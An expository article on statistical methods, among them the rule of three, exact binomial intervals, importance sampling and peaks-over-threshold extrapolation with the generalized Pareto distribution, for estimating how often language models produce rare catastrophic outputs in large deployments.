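# Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic outputs of language models from limited sampling

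## What is being estimated, and why does ordinary testing run out?

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and most products then pick one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and before release they check the result by running a set of test prompts and counting the bad answers. A rare catastrophic output is one that could do serious harm and that occurs too rarely to show up in such a test but often enough to show up in ordinary use. Usable instructions for making a poison gas are a typical example.

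Both parts of that definition can be true at once because tests are so much smaller than deployments. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for deployed models. The best public counts are for OpenAI's ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), as quoted in National Review, reports 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users by July 2025, or about 2.6 billion a day. OpenAI's own figure from the same summer was over 3 billion a day, according to Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users*. Both counts are probably low by now, since OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users at more than 1 billion. They also cover a product, which may run several models. Still, a billion queries, the round number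 used in the calculations that follow, is only about nine hours of ChatGPT's 2025 traffic.

### Which prompt arrives, and which output the model samples

Both the prompt and the model's output are random. Users send prompts with certain frequencies (the input distribution), and the model samples one of many possible outputs for each prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, treat these as two separate axes of safety testing. They argue that most existing work explores only the inputs, by trying many prompts and sampling one or a few outputs from each.

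A model that fails once in a million queries might have a trigger, one prompt in a million on which it fails every time, or it might fail on any prompt with a probability of one in a million. The number of failures in deployment would look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A developer who finds the trigger prompt can block it or train the model on it. If the risk is spread evenly over all prompts, there is no particular prompt to block, and a user who gets a refusal can ask again. The two cases also need different tests, because sampling ten thousand outputs from one harmless-looking prompt gives no information about a trigger elsewhere.

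Studies differ in which sources of randomness they include. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) always take the model's most probable token, so the output depends on the prompt alone. They estimate the probability that a prompt drawn from a specified input distribution leads to a specified output, and they call the task low probability estimation when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. Angell and colleagues mostly hold a prompt fixed and study the spread of outputs. Jones and colleagues include both sources because they want to forecast what happens when many different prompts each get a sampled answer.

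We also need to decide what counts as a failure. A judge, which is a model or classifier, reads the output and gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a severity score that is higher for worse outputs. Wu and Hilton use an event that needs no interpretation: whether the model ranks a particular token highest. Angell and colleagues use the judge from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. It gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they count scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful and lower scores as safe.

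Reducing a severity score to a pass-or-fail verdict discards information, which matters when failures are rare. If 10,000 outputs contain no failures, the verdicts are all zeros, whether the model never came near a harmful answer or gave half of a dangerous recipe several hundred times. Severity scores would distinguish these two cases. Methods that extrapolate need such graded data, whereas methods that make failures more common and then correct for it can work with verdicts alone. Jones and colleagues get a graded quantity from yes-or-no verdicts by using the probability that a given prompt produces a failure, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

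### Four measures of risk

That probability is the elicitation probability. For a prompt x, write

p(x) = the probability that B(o) = 1, where o is an output that the model samples for x,

and B is the judge's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a tester samples 1,000 outputs for one prompt and 3 of them fail, the estimate of p(x) is 0.003. Jones and colleagues build three further quantities on it, for n prompts x₁, …, xₙ from the input distribution:

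- Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the n prompts: max p(xᵢ).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level τ: the probability that p(x) > τ for a prompt x from the input distribution.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once: 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

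In the formula for aggregate risk, each factor is the chance that one prompt does not cause a failure. Multiplying the factors gives the chance of no failures across all the prompts, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance of at least one failure.

Which of two models is safer can depend on which of these measures we use. Suppose there are five equally common prompts. Model A fails 30% of the time on one prompt and never on the other four, while Model B fails 10% of the time on every prompt.

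| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation probabilities | 0.30, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Worst-query risk | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Behaviour frequency, τ = 0.20 | 20% | 0% |
| Behaviour frequency, τ = 0.05 | 20% | 100% |
| Aggregate risk | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Model A has the higher worst-query risk, but model B has the higher aggregate risk (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Behaviour frequency can rank either model as worse, depending on the tester's choice of τ. Angell and colleagues report a similar reversal between real models. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 samples per prompt.

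Which measure to use depends on how the harm would come about. Worst-query risk matters if someone has found a good attack and can repeat it. If a single dangerous answer to anyone would be a catastrophe, aggregate risk matters instead. Jones and colleagues found in their experiments that aggregate risk can be very high even when each prompt looks fine on its own. For example, ten million queries, each with an elicitation probability of one in a million, have a worst-query risk of one in a million and an aggregate risk of 99.995%.

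Aggregate risk saturates at this scale. Once a failure is nearly certain, aggregate risk no longer distinguishes ten failures from ten thousand, and the expected number of failures (the sum of the elicitation probabilities) becomes more informative. The two are approximately equal when the expected number is well below one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues also treat them as approximately equal for a million queries with a failure probability of one in a million each, but in that case the expected number of failures is one and the chance of at least one failure is only 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

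Most of these distinctions disappear in Wu and Hilton's setting, where the output has no randomness. Every elicitation probability is then 0 or 1, so behaviour frequency equals the failure rate per query for every τ with 0 ≤ τ < 1.

### What naive sampling gives

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to draw n prompts from the input distribution, let the unmodified model answer each once, and divide the number of failures by n. This is called naive sampling, or Monte Carlo sampling. It needs no theory about the model, and on average it gives the right answer. But when the true rate p is far below 1/n, the count is almost always zero, and, as Wu and Hilton point out, we can't use a zero count to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

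A zero does rule out high rates, though, and it is easy to work out which. If each query fails with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the rate at which so clean a run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Any rate above 3/n would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound.

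After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.0003. Over a billion queries, that result is compatible with about 300,000 failures. It is also compatible with none, because the bound is an upper limit on p, not an estimate of it. Lowering the confidence level to 80% helps little, since the 3 becomes 1.6 and the bound still allows about 160,000 failures. Only more tests reduce the bound substantially, and doubling the number of tests halves it. To reduce it to one expected failure in a billion queries, a tester needs three billion tests without a failure. The same ratio holds at every scale, so a test that meets this standard must be about three times as large as the deployment.

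This is the favourable case, because the derivation assumes that the tests are independent and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Independence fails easily, for example when a tester takes 100 outputs from each of 100 prompts. If failure depends mainly on the prompt, those 10,000 results give little more information than 100 independent tests, and the bound is nearer to 0.03 than to 0.0003. The distributions can also differ. A benchmark of only harmful requests measures the failure rate among harmful requests, and converting that to a rate per query requires the share of such requests in real traffic. If that share were one in 10,000, a failure rate of one in 1,000 on the benchmark would mean one failure in ten million queries overall, provided that the remaining traffic is safe.

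An actual estimate of p costs much more than an upper bound. Each test is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability p, and a toss of this kind has variance p(1 − p). The average of n tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of that, and dividing it by p gives the relative standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

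In a test of n samples with failure probability p, the expected number of failures is np. The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester collects. A relative error of 10% requires 100 failures, because 1/√100 = 0.1. At p = 10⁻⁶, collecting 100 failures takes about 10⁸ samples, which is as many messages as ChatGPT's users sent in nearly an hour in mid-2025, and the judge has to evaluate every output.

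Researchers run into this problem when they need a true value to compare their methods with. Wu and Hilton obtained theirs by running 2³² samples (about 4.3 billion) through transformers of one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards. Their target probabilities went down to 10⁻⁹. At that probability, 4.3 billion samples yield about four expected failures, so the relative error of the "true" value is close to 50%. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs for each of 313 prompts, over three million per model. For a prompt with an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 samples yield one expected failure, and the relative error is about 100%.

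With so few failures, the textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, is also unreliable. After zero failures it runs from 0 to 0, as if the test had proved the model safe. The common remedy is the exact interval that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, which extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any number of failures. Given k failures in n tests, the upper end is the true rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures falls to 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or more falls to 2.5%. The calculation uses exact probabilities rather than a bell-curve approximation. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Because failures come in whole numbers, the coverage is usually slightly above 95% and the interval somewhat wider than necessary.

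One failure in 10,000 tests shows how little a single event settles. The point estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in ten thousand, a factor of 220 between the ends. Over a billion queries that is anything from 2,500 failures to more than 550,000. With 100 failures in 10⁸ tests the interval shrinks to between 0.81 and 1.22 in a million. (With no failures at all, its upper end is 3.7/n rather than 3/n, since half of the permitted 5% error goes to the lower end. The one-sided version gives the rule of three.)

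### Three ways past the limit

When a test produces no failures, more careful statistics on that count cannot improve the estimate. Further progress requires information that naive sampling does not use, such as near misses. If higher severity scores or elicitation probabilities become rarer in a regular pattern, a tester can fit a curve to the highest ones and extend it past the worst value in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and far tails, describes what kind of curve to expect and under which conditions. The extrapolation assumes that the pattern continues beyond the observed values.

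A tester can also use importance sampling, which makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects the estimate. Wu and Hilton change the input distribution so that prompts likely to cause the rare output come up more often. Angell and colleagues keep the prompt the same and sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. In both cases, the tester multiplies each failure by its original probability divided by its probability after the change, so a failure that the change made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. But the tester must still produce some failures, and Wu and Hilton warn that importance sampling will probably find none either when failing inputs are hard to find.

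Their other approach, activation extrapolation, can give a positive probability for a rare output that has never occurred in any test. A tester runs the model on ordinary prompts and records numbers that the network computes on its way to an output, including the score it gives to each possible next token. The tester then fits a probability distribution to these numbers and calculates how much of it lies in the region where the model would produce the rare output. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the fitted distribution holds far from the recorded data.

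## How does the peaks-over-threshold method extrapolate beyond the data?

Suppose a score of 10 would count as a catastrophe, and a tester samples 10,000 outputs. Of these, 500 score above 2, about 180 above 3, about 70 above 4, and none as high as 10. The number falls by a factor of roughly 2.7 with each extra point, so the tester could guess how often outputs would reach 10 by assuming that this pattern continues. The peaks-over-threshold method formalizes that guess. The tester fits a two-parameter curve to only the scores above a high threshold, then extends the curve to the target score.

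Many curves would fit the observed scores about equally well but diverge beyond them, so extrapolating requires a reason to choose one. Two limit theorems from extreme value theory provide that reason.

### Two limit theorems

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is about maxima. Draw n values independently from one distribution, keep the largest, and ask how this maximum varies from batch to batch. Bigger batches tend to have bigger maxima, so we shift and rescale the maximum to make batches of different sizes comparable. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko in 1943, showed that if the rescaled maximum settles down to any distribution at all as n grows (other than a single fixed value), then, with a suitable choice of units, that distribution has the form

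P(rescaled maximum ≤ z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ))

This result does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. Averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve almost regardless of the distribution the draws came from. The distribution of maxima likewise depends on the original distribution almost entirely through the shape parameter ξ, which the tester has to estimate.

To use this theorem directly, a tester would divide the scores into blocks and keep only the highest score in each. Danielsson (2015), in *Extreme Value Theory*, lecture slides on financial risk, calls this approach rather wasteful of data. With 100 blocks of 100 outputs, the tester discards 9,900 scores. These include the second-highest score of the whole test if it falls in the same block as the highest.

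The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from 1974 and 1975, makes use of every value above a threshold. Write S for the score of an output and u for the threshold. An output that scores above u is an exceedance, and S − u is its excess. As u rises towards the highest possible score, the distribution of the excesses approaches the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

P(S − u > y, given that S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

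The scale parameter σ sets the typical size of an excess. The formula is undefined at ξ = 0, so its limit exp(−y/σ) is used instead.

The same expression appears in both theorems because both depend on the probability that a single draw exceeds a high value. If each draw exceeds some high value x with a small probability p, then m draws all stay below x with probability (1 − p)^m, which is close to exp(−mp). Comparing this with the formula for maxima shows that mp must behave like (1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ), where z is the rescaled x. So the probability of exceeding a high value has this form too. Dividing the probability of exceeding u + y by the probability of exceeding u gives the GPD.

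Padoan and Rizzelli (2023), in *Strong convergence of peaks over a threshold*, recount that the maxima converge if and only if the exceedances do, and that ξ is the same in both limits. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, noted that the condition needed for this convergence holds for all common continuous distributions. Scores from a judge that gives only a handful of distinct values are not continuous, so whether the condition holds for language model outputs is a separate question.

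### Three kinds of tail

If ξ is above zero, the tail is heavy, meaning that probabilities fall off as a power of the excess, so very large values remain plausible. At ξ = 0.5, doubling an already large excess makes it only about four times rarer. Student's t-distribution and the Pareto distribution, once a standard model of incomes, have heavy tails, and Danielsson treats returns on financial assets as heavy-tailed too.

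At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, so raising the level by σ multiplies the probability of exceeding it by 1/e, or about 0.37. The exponential distribution has exactly this kind of tail, and the normal distribution's tail approaches it as the threshold rises.

If ξ is below zero, the curve reaches zero at a finite score, u − σ/ξ, and assigns no probability to higher scores. The simplest case is the uniform distribution, in which every value between two limits is equally likely and ξ = −1.

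The probability of a large excess depends strongly on ξ. One excess in 36 is larger than 10σ at ξ = 0.5, compared with one in 22,000 at ξ = 0. At ξ = −0.5, no excess can be larger than 2σ.

What makes the GPD suitable for extrapolation is a property called threshold stability. Suppose the excesses over u follow a GPD exactly, and we raise the threshold to v. Then the probability that a score above v exceeds v + y is

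(1 + ξ(v + y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) / (1 + ξ(v − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) = (1 + ξy/(σ + ξ(v − u)))^(−1/ξ)

This is also a GPD, with the same ξ but a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). If the GPD already holds at u, the tester can therefore estimate ξ from moderately bad outputs and apply it to far worse ones.

### From scores to a probability

The tester scores n outputs, chooses a threshold u, counts the k exceedances and subtracts u from each to get the excesses y₁, …, y_k. The next step is to find ξ and σ, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the pair of values under which the observed excesses would have been most probable. In practice a computer searches for the pair that maximises

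−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × [ln(1 + ξy₁/σ) + … + ln(1 + ξy_k/σ)]

With ξ fixed at 0, the best σ is the average excess. Fitting is harder when ξ is negative, because the likelihood can grow without limit as the upper end of the curve moves down to the largest observation, so the software must search for a sensible local maximum (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*). The standard theory of the estimates' accuracy also requires ξ > −1/2.

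Finally, the tester multiplies two probabilities: that an output exceeds the threshold, and that an exceedance goes on to exceed the target score x.

P(S > x) ≈ (k/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

All of the extrapolation comes from the other factor, since k/n is a naive sampling estimate that needs no tail theory. With several hundred exceedances, k/n is accurate to within a few per cent.

The formula also works in reverse. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, use it that way to find the level that an observation exceeds with a chosen small probability p:

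x = u + (σ/ξ) × ((k/(np))^ξ − 1)

### A worked extrapolation

In this example, k = 500 of n = 10,000 outputs score above the threshold u = 2. The scale parameter σ is 1, and a score of 10 marks a catastrophe, so the catastrophe level is eight scale units above the threshold. Only the shape parameter ξ varies in the table below.

| ξ | P(S > 10) | Expected outputs above 10 in a billion | Score that one output in a billion exceeds |
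| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 | 10.3 |
| 0 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 | 19.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 140,000 | 50.9 |

The estimated probability is 0.05 × e⁻⁸ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for ξ = 0, 0.05 × 1.8⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for ξ = 0.1, and 0.05 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ for ξ = −0.1. The estimates at ξ = 0.1 and ξ = −0.1 differ by a factor of about 27,000. At ξ = −0.1 the curve ends at 12, so any higher score has an estimated probability of zero.

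Five hundred exceedances would look much the same in all three cases. Half of them would score below about 2.7 whichever value of ξ was correct, and the top 5% would start at 4.6, 5.0 or 5.5. Only the few highest scores would differ much. The highest score in the test would typically be near 6.6, 8.2 or 10.6, but it varies a lot between tests even when ξ is the same.

The standard error of the estimated ξ is approximately (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.045 for 500 exceedances at ξ = 0. Since 0.1 is only a little over two standard errors from 0, 500 exceedances are barely enough to distinguish the rows of the table. If the estimate is exactly 0, a 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.09 to 0.09. With σ still fixed at 1, the probability of a score above 10 then ranges from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to between about 50 and 120,000 catastrophes in a billion queries.

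Fixing σ keeps the arithmetic simple but exaggerates the spread somewhat. In a real fit, a high estimate of ξ tends to come with a low estimate of σ (the correlation is about −0.7 when ξ is near 0), because a sample with a few large excesses can be explained by either a heavier tail or a larger scale. If σ moves with ξ in the typical way, the range narrows to between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, which is still a factor of about 200.

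Halving the standard error of ξ takes four times as many exceedances. Zhou (2026) calculated in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that a tester comparing two language models needs at least 1,570 exceedances from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between their shape parameters, at the usual 5% significance level. If the top 5% of outputs count as exceedances, that means at least 31,400 outputs per model. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many.

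### Choosing the threshold

The tester has to choose the threshold. The excesses approach a GPD only as the threshold rises, so a low threshold lets in ordinary outputs that do not follow the GPD, and these outnumber the extreme outputs and bias the fit. A high threshold leaves few exceedances, which makes the estimates noisy. At u = 2 in the example, the tester has 500 exceedances. Raising the threshold to u = 5 would leave about 25 if ξ = 0, and the standard error of ξ would rise from 0.045 to 0.2.

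Two plots are the traditional aids, and Belzile and Davison trace both to Davison and Smith (1990), in *Models for exceedances over high thresholds*. The mean-excess plot shows, for each candidate threshold v, the average amount by which the scores above v exceed it. When the GPD holds above u and ξ < 1, this average is

(σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

The formula gives a straight line in v that rises for a heavy tail, stays flat for an exponential tail and falls for a bounded tail. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) recommends choosing the lowest threshold above which the plot looks straight. In the worked example, the mean excess at v = 6 would be 0.5, 1.0 or 1.6, depending on ξ. But those averages would come from only about 3, 9 or 17 outputs respectively, so the plot is noisiest on the right, where the tails differ most.

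For a parameter-stability plot, the tester refits the GPD at a series of thresholds and plots the estimates of ξ with their intervals. Threshold stability implies that ξ and the adjusted scale, σ − ξu, should stay constant once the threshold u is high enough. The tester again usually chooses the lowest threshold from which the plot is level, allowing for the intervals. However, estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so they can look steady only because they share the same errors.

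Choosing a threshold from these plots takes judgement. In *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2015) examined stability plots for ocean wave heights and noticed a level stretch near the 70% point of the data. They conceded that one could argue for a lower threshold and that the plots offered no objective way to choose. In *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023) calculate the threshold instead. At each candidate threshold, they resample the exceedances many times, refit the GPD each time, and measure how far the fitted quantiles are from those of the resampled data. (A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data lies.) They choose the threshold with the smallest average distance.

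Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for selecting the threshold and find none of them entirely satisfactory. In most data the transition from the bulk to the tail is gradual, so there is no single correct threshold. They also ran simulations in which the threshold was chosen with knowledge of the true answer. The best threshold for estimating the level that one observation in a thousand exceeds usually kept the top 10 to 13% of the data. This threshold is lower than the theory might suggest because the estimates improve so much with a larger sample. It isn't a safe rule for estimating more extreme levels, where a small bias in ξ causes much larger errors.

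They then applied the procedures to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016, which included 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm. The methods based on the GPD or its extensions gave thresholds from 14 mm, with 663 exceedances, to 53 mm, with 34. The estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but those of the 100-year level (the daily total with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any one year) ranged only from 108 to 125 mm.

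A second group of methods mostly used Hill's estimator, a popular alternative that assumes a heavy tail. Their estimates of the 100-year level ranged from 48 to 348 mm. Hill's estimator has a smaller variance than maximum likelihood when the tail is heavy, but it can't return a zero or negative ξ, so much of the result depends on that assumption. The GPD is a better choice for severity scores because testers don't know what type of tail the scores have.

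### Testing the fit and stating the uncertainty

The GPD may fit the exceedances poorly even when the stability plot is level. To check the fit, a tester can plot the observed excesses, from smallest to largest, against the values that the fitted curve predicts for them, and see whether the points follow the diagonal. The Anderson–Darling and Cramér–von Mises tests each measure the distance between the observed distribution of the excesses and the fitted one, with the Anderson–Darling test giving more weight to the ends. The tester then simulates samples from the fitted GPD, refits the GPD to each one, and finds how often the resulting distance is at least as large as the observed one. If that happens less than 5% of the time, say, the tester rejects the GPD at this threshold.

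With 50 exceedances, almost any smooth, decreasing curve will pass such a test, so passing is weak evidence that the curve is right. A tester who tries 20 thresholds until one passes has also run 20 tests, and because they reuse the same data, the standard corrections for multiple testing do not strictly apply. More fundamentally, the test can check the curve only where there are data. In the worked example, a score of 10 lies beyond the typical highest score for two of the three values of ξ, and no test of fit can check the curve there.

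The estimate also needs a confidence interval, and the choice of method matters more than usual because the uncertainty is lopsided. In the worked example with ξ estimated at 0, when σ varies along with ξ, the upper end of the range is about 4 times the estimate and the lower end is about 1/45 of it. The quickest method, the delta method, treats the estimate as roughly normal and puts the same margin on both sides. Applied directly to a tiny probability, it can easily produce a negative lower limit.

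Profile likelihood handles the asymmetry better. For each candidate value of the probability of exceeding x, the tester finds the ξ and σ that fit the data best while producing that probability, then measures how far the log-likelihood of this fit falls below the overall maximum. The 95% interval contains every candidate for which this drop is at most 1.92, so it can extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other.

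With the bootstrap, the tester instead draws many new samples from the data, repeats the whole estimate on each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the new samples come from all n outputs rather than from the k exceedances, the interval also reflects the uncertainty in k/n.

Pasche and colleagues compared the delta method, the bootstrap and profile likelihood for extreme quantiles. They found that profile likelihood usually represents the asymmetry best and gives the most cautious upper limit, while the bootstrap's upper limit is not always cautious enough. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) reports similar results for a model of block maxima, where bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should. The delta method could also give inconsistent limits in that model, such as a lower limit for the 200-year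 level that was below the one for the 100-year level. A release decision depends on the upper limit on the risk, so profile likelihood looks like the sensible default, although it sometimes runs into numerical difficulties.

These intervals normally omit uncertainty about the choice of threshold. The tester picks u, often after looking at the plots, and then calculates the interval as if u had been fixed in advance. To account for this uncertainty, Northrop and colleagues average the results over several thresholds, giving more weight to those whose fits better predict observations left out of the fit.

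A related approach averages over the parameters. Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, use the predictive distribution, which describes the next exceedance rather than the parameters of the curve. The Bayesian version combines the curves for all plausible pairs of ξ and σ, weighting each pair by how well it agrees with the data and with prior assumptions. If we gave the three rows of the earlier table equal weight, for illustration, the average probability of a score above 10 would be 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is three times the estimate at ξ = 0, and nearly all of it comes from the row with ξ = 0.1. Reporting only the best-fitting curve leaves out this contribution.

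### How far is too far?

Padoan and Rizzelli also derive how the error grows as the target gets rarer. Let d be how many times rarer the target is than an ordinary exceedance. In the worked example with ξ = 0, one output in 20 is an exceedance and one in 60,000 scores above 10, so d is about 3,000. Their bound on the relative error of the estimated probability grows with ln d for a heavy tail, with (ln d)² for an exponential tail, and with a power of d for a bounded tail. The bound leaves out constants, so it doesn't give the size of the error in a particular test. Bounded tails, which look safest, eventually become the hardest to extrapolate, because a small error in the estimated end point can turn a small probability into zero.

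In the worked example, raising ξ from 0 by one standard error, with σ fixed, multiplies the estimated probability of a score above 10 by 3, and lowering it by one standard error divides the estimate by 7. For a score above 19.7, which has a probability of one in a billion if ξ = 0, the same changes multiply the estimate by about 100 or divide it by nearly 40 million.

That is sampling error, which shrinks as k grows. The error from using a limit theorem at a finite threshold shrinks only if the threshold rises too. Belzile and Davison show this with the normal distribution, whose limiting ξ is 0. They fitted the GPD to ten million normal values above the distribution's 95% point, far more than any real study would have, and estimated ξ at −0.117. The fitted curve was very accurate down to tail probabilities of about one in 10,000 among the exceedances, which covers the range that most applications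 need. But a negative ξ implies an end point, here about 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. The curve assigns zero probability to values beyond it, though a normal variable exceeds it several times in a billion draws.

The method became established through its use on floods and insurance losses. Hydrologists began to model threshold exceedances around 1970. The "peaks" were originally the highest readings from each flood or storm, and hydrologists kept only these so that one event would not count several times. Actuaries fit the GPD to large claims, such as those from major fires, to price cover for losses bigger than any they have recorded. In both fields the quantity has natural units, long records exist, and later events show whether the estimates were good. Pasche and colleagues tested their version on one-day-ahead forecasts of river flow, where the standard method gave intervals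 either infinitely wide or too narrow. Extrapolating with the GPD brought the coverage closer to the required level.

These applications also tend to require only modest extrapolation. The Padua record covers 139 summers, so a 100-year level is barely an extrapolation, which helps explain why such different values of ξ led to such similar answers. Going from 10,000 test outputs to a billion queries means going 100,000 times beyond the sample. Even a 100,000-year level for Padua would be only about 700 times the length of the record. If we extend two of the fits from the rainfall comparison that far, the estimate rises from 108 mm at 100 years to roughly 280 mm with ξ = 0.07, and from 125 mm to roughly 700 mm with ξ = 0.24.

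## Which assumptions does the method need, and do language model outputs meet them?

Extending a fitted curve to 100,000 years or a billion queries gives a meaningful result only if seven assumptions hold, and language models can violate all of them. Testers can at least partly fix most of these violations by sampling differently, changing the score or using more realistic prompts. The hardest assumption to defend is that catastrophic outputs come from the same process as the milder ones in the test, because the test data alone cannot confirm it.

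### Independent draws from one fixed distribution

The fit assumes that exceedances are independent. As with the rule of three, many outputs from a few prompts provide less information than the same number of independent outputs, so the true standard error of ξ can be much larger than the usual (1 + ξ)/√k.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer, so one prompt may reveal little about another. Angell and colleagues had a second model rewrite 309 harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For a query asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer the original harmfully with a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², and the worst rewrite with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³. The simplest solution is to sample one output from each of many prompts. A tester who samples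 each prompt more than once should at least bootstrap whole prompts, together with their paraphrases, so that the confidence interval reflects the number of separate requests.

The method also assumes that the distribution stays fixed, but commercial products change often. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For the typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain part of this variation. A tester can use the most recent traffic and repeat the estimate after each update, but each estimate still describes the period its data came from.

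### A tail regular enough for the limit theorem

The excesses approach a GPD only if the tail declines smoothly enough. The number of coin tosses until the first head is a counterexample. It is always a whole number, and raising the threshold doesn't make the steps between values any smaller relative to the excesses, so the excesses never approach a GPD. Scores on a fine scale seldom have this problem. A more likely problem is slow convergence, where the excesses get close to a GPD only at thresholds far beyond the data.

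In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Winter Simulation Conference, 2025), Ahn, Juneja and colleagues studied how many samples a tester needs to estimate a tail probability p to within 10% with 95% confidence. By their count, naive sampling takes about 480/p samples, or 480 million at p = 10⁻⁶. They then drew data from an exact generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), so the limit theorem introduced no error. Fitting the GPD still took more samples than naive sampling when the target probability was of order 10⁻⁶ or larger.

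That finding is specific to a heavy tail (ξ = 0.5) and to the estimators Ahn and colleagues used, which were an adaptive version of Hill's estimator for ξ and a median of block averages for the scale. At ξ = 0.5 the GPD has infinite variance, so averages converge slowly, and the paper's theoretical guarantee covers only ξ below 0.5. Maximum likelihood, the fitting method described earlier, should do far better in the same setting. Its standard large-sample formula gives about 430,000 samples at p = 10⁻⁶, roughly a thousandth of what naive sampling needs.

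The paper's other experiment, described in only a few lines, is harder to dismiss. It used a density proportional to (ln(1 + x)/(1 + x))³, which meets the conditions of the theorem, but the logarithm changes so slowly that the tail still differs appreciably from a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) at practical thresholds. For a probability of about 10⁻⁶, the estimate was off by more than 10% across a wide range of thresholds, even with over a billion samples. With that many samples, naive sampling would have produced about 1,000 hits, for a relative error of about 3%.

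Deployment at the scale of a billion queries involves much rarer events than those in the paper, so the paper's results do not rule out extrapolation there. They do suggest that testers should count failures directly when they can collect enough samples. The choice of curve can also affect the estimate more than the precision of the fit does. For one dataset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, a normal distribution gave a probability of about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ for values above 16.3, and a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) gave one about 1,000 times higher.

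### A threshold already inside the tail

A threshold that works for one model may be too low for its successor. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) fits generalized Pareto distributions to a system's losses while the system is still being trained, and describes choosing the threshold by hand as impractical because it has to be done so often. Fine-tuning a chat model raises the same problem, but less often. A tester who compares two versions should choose a threshold for each and check both fits.

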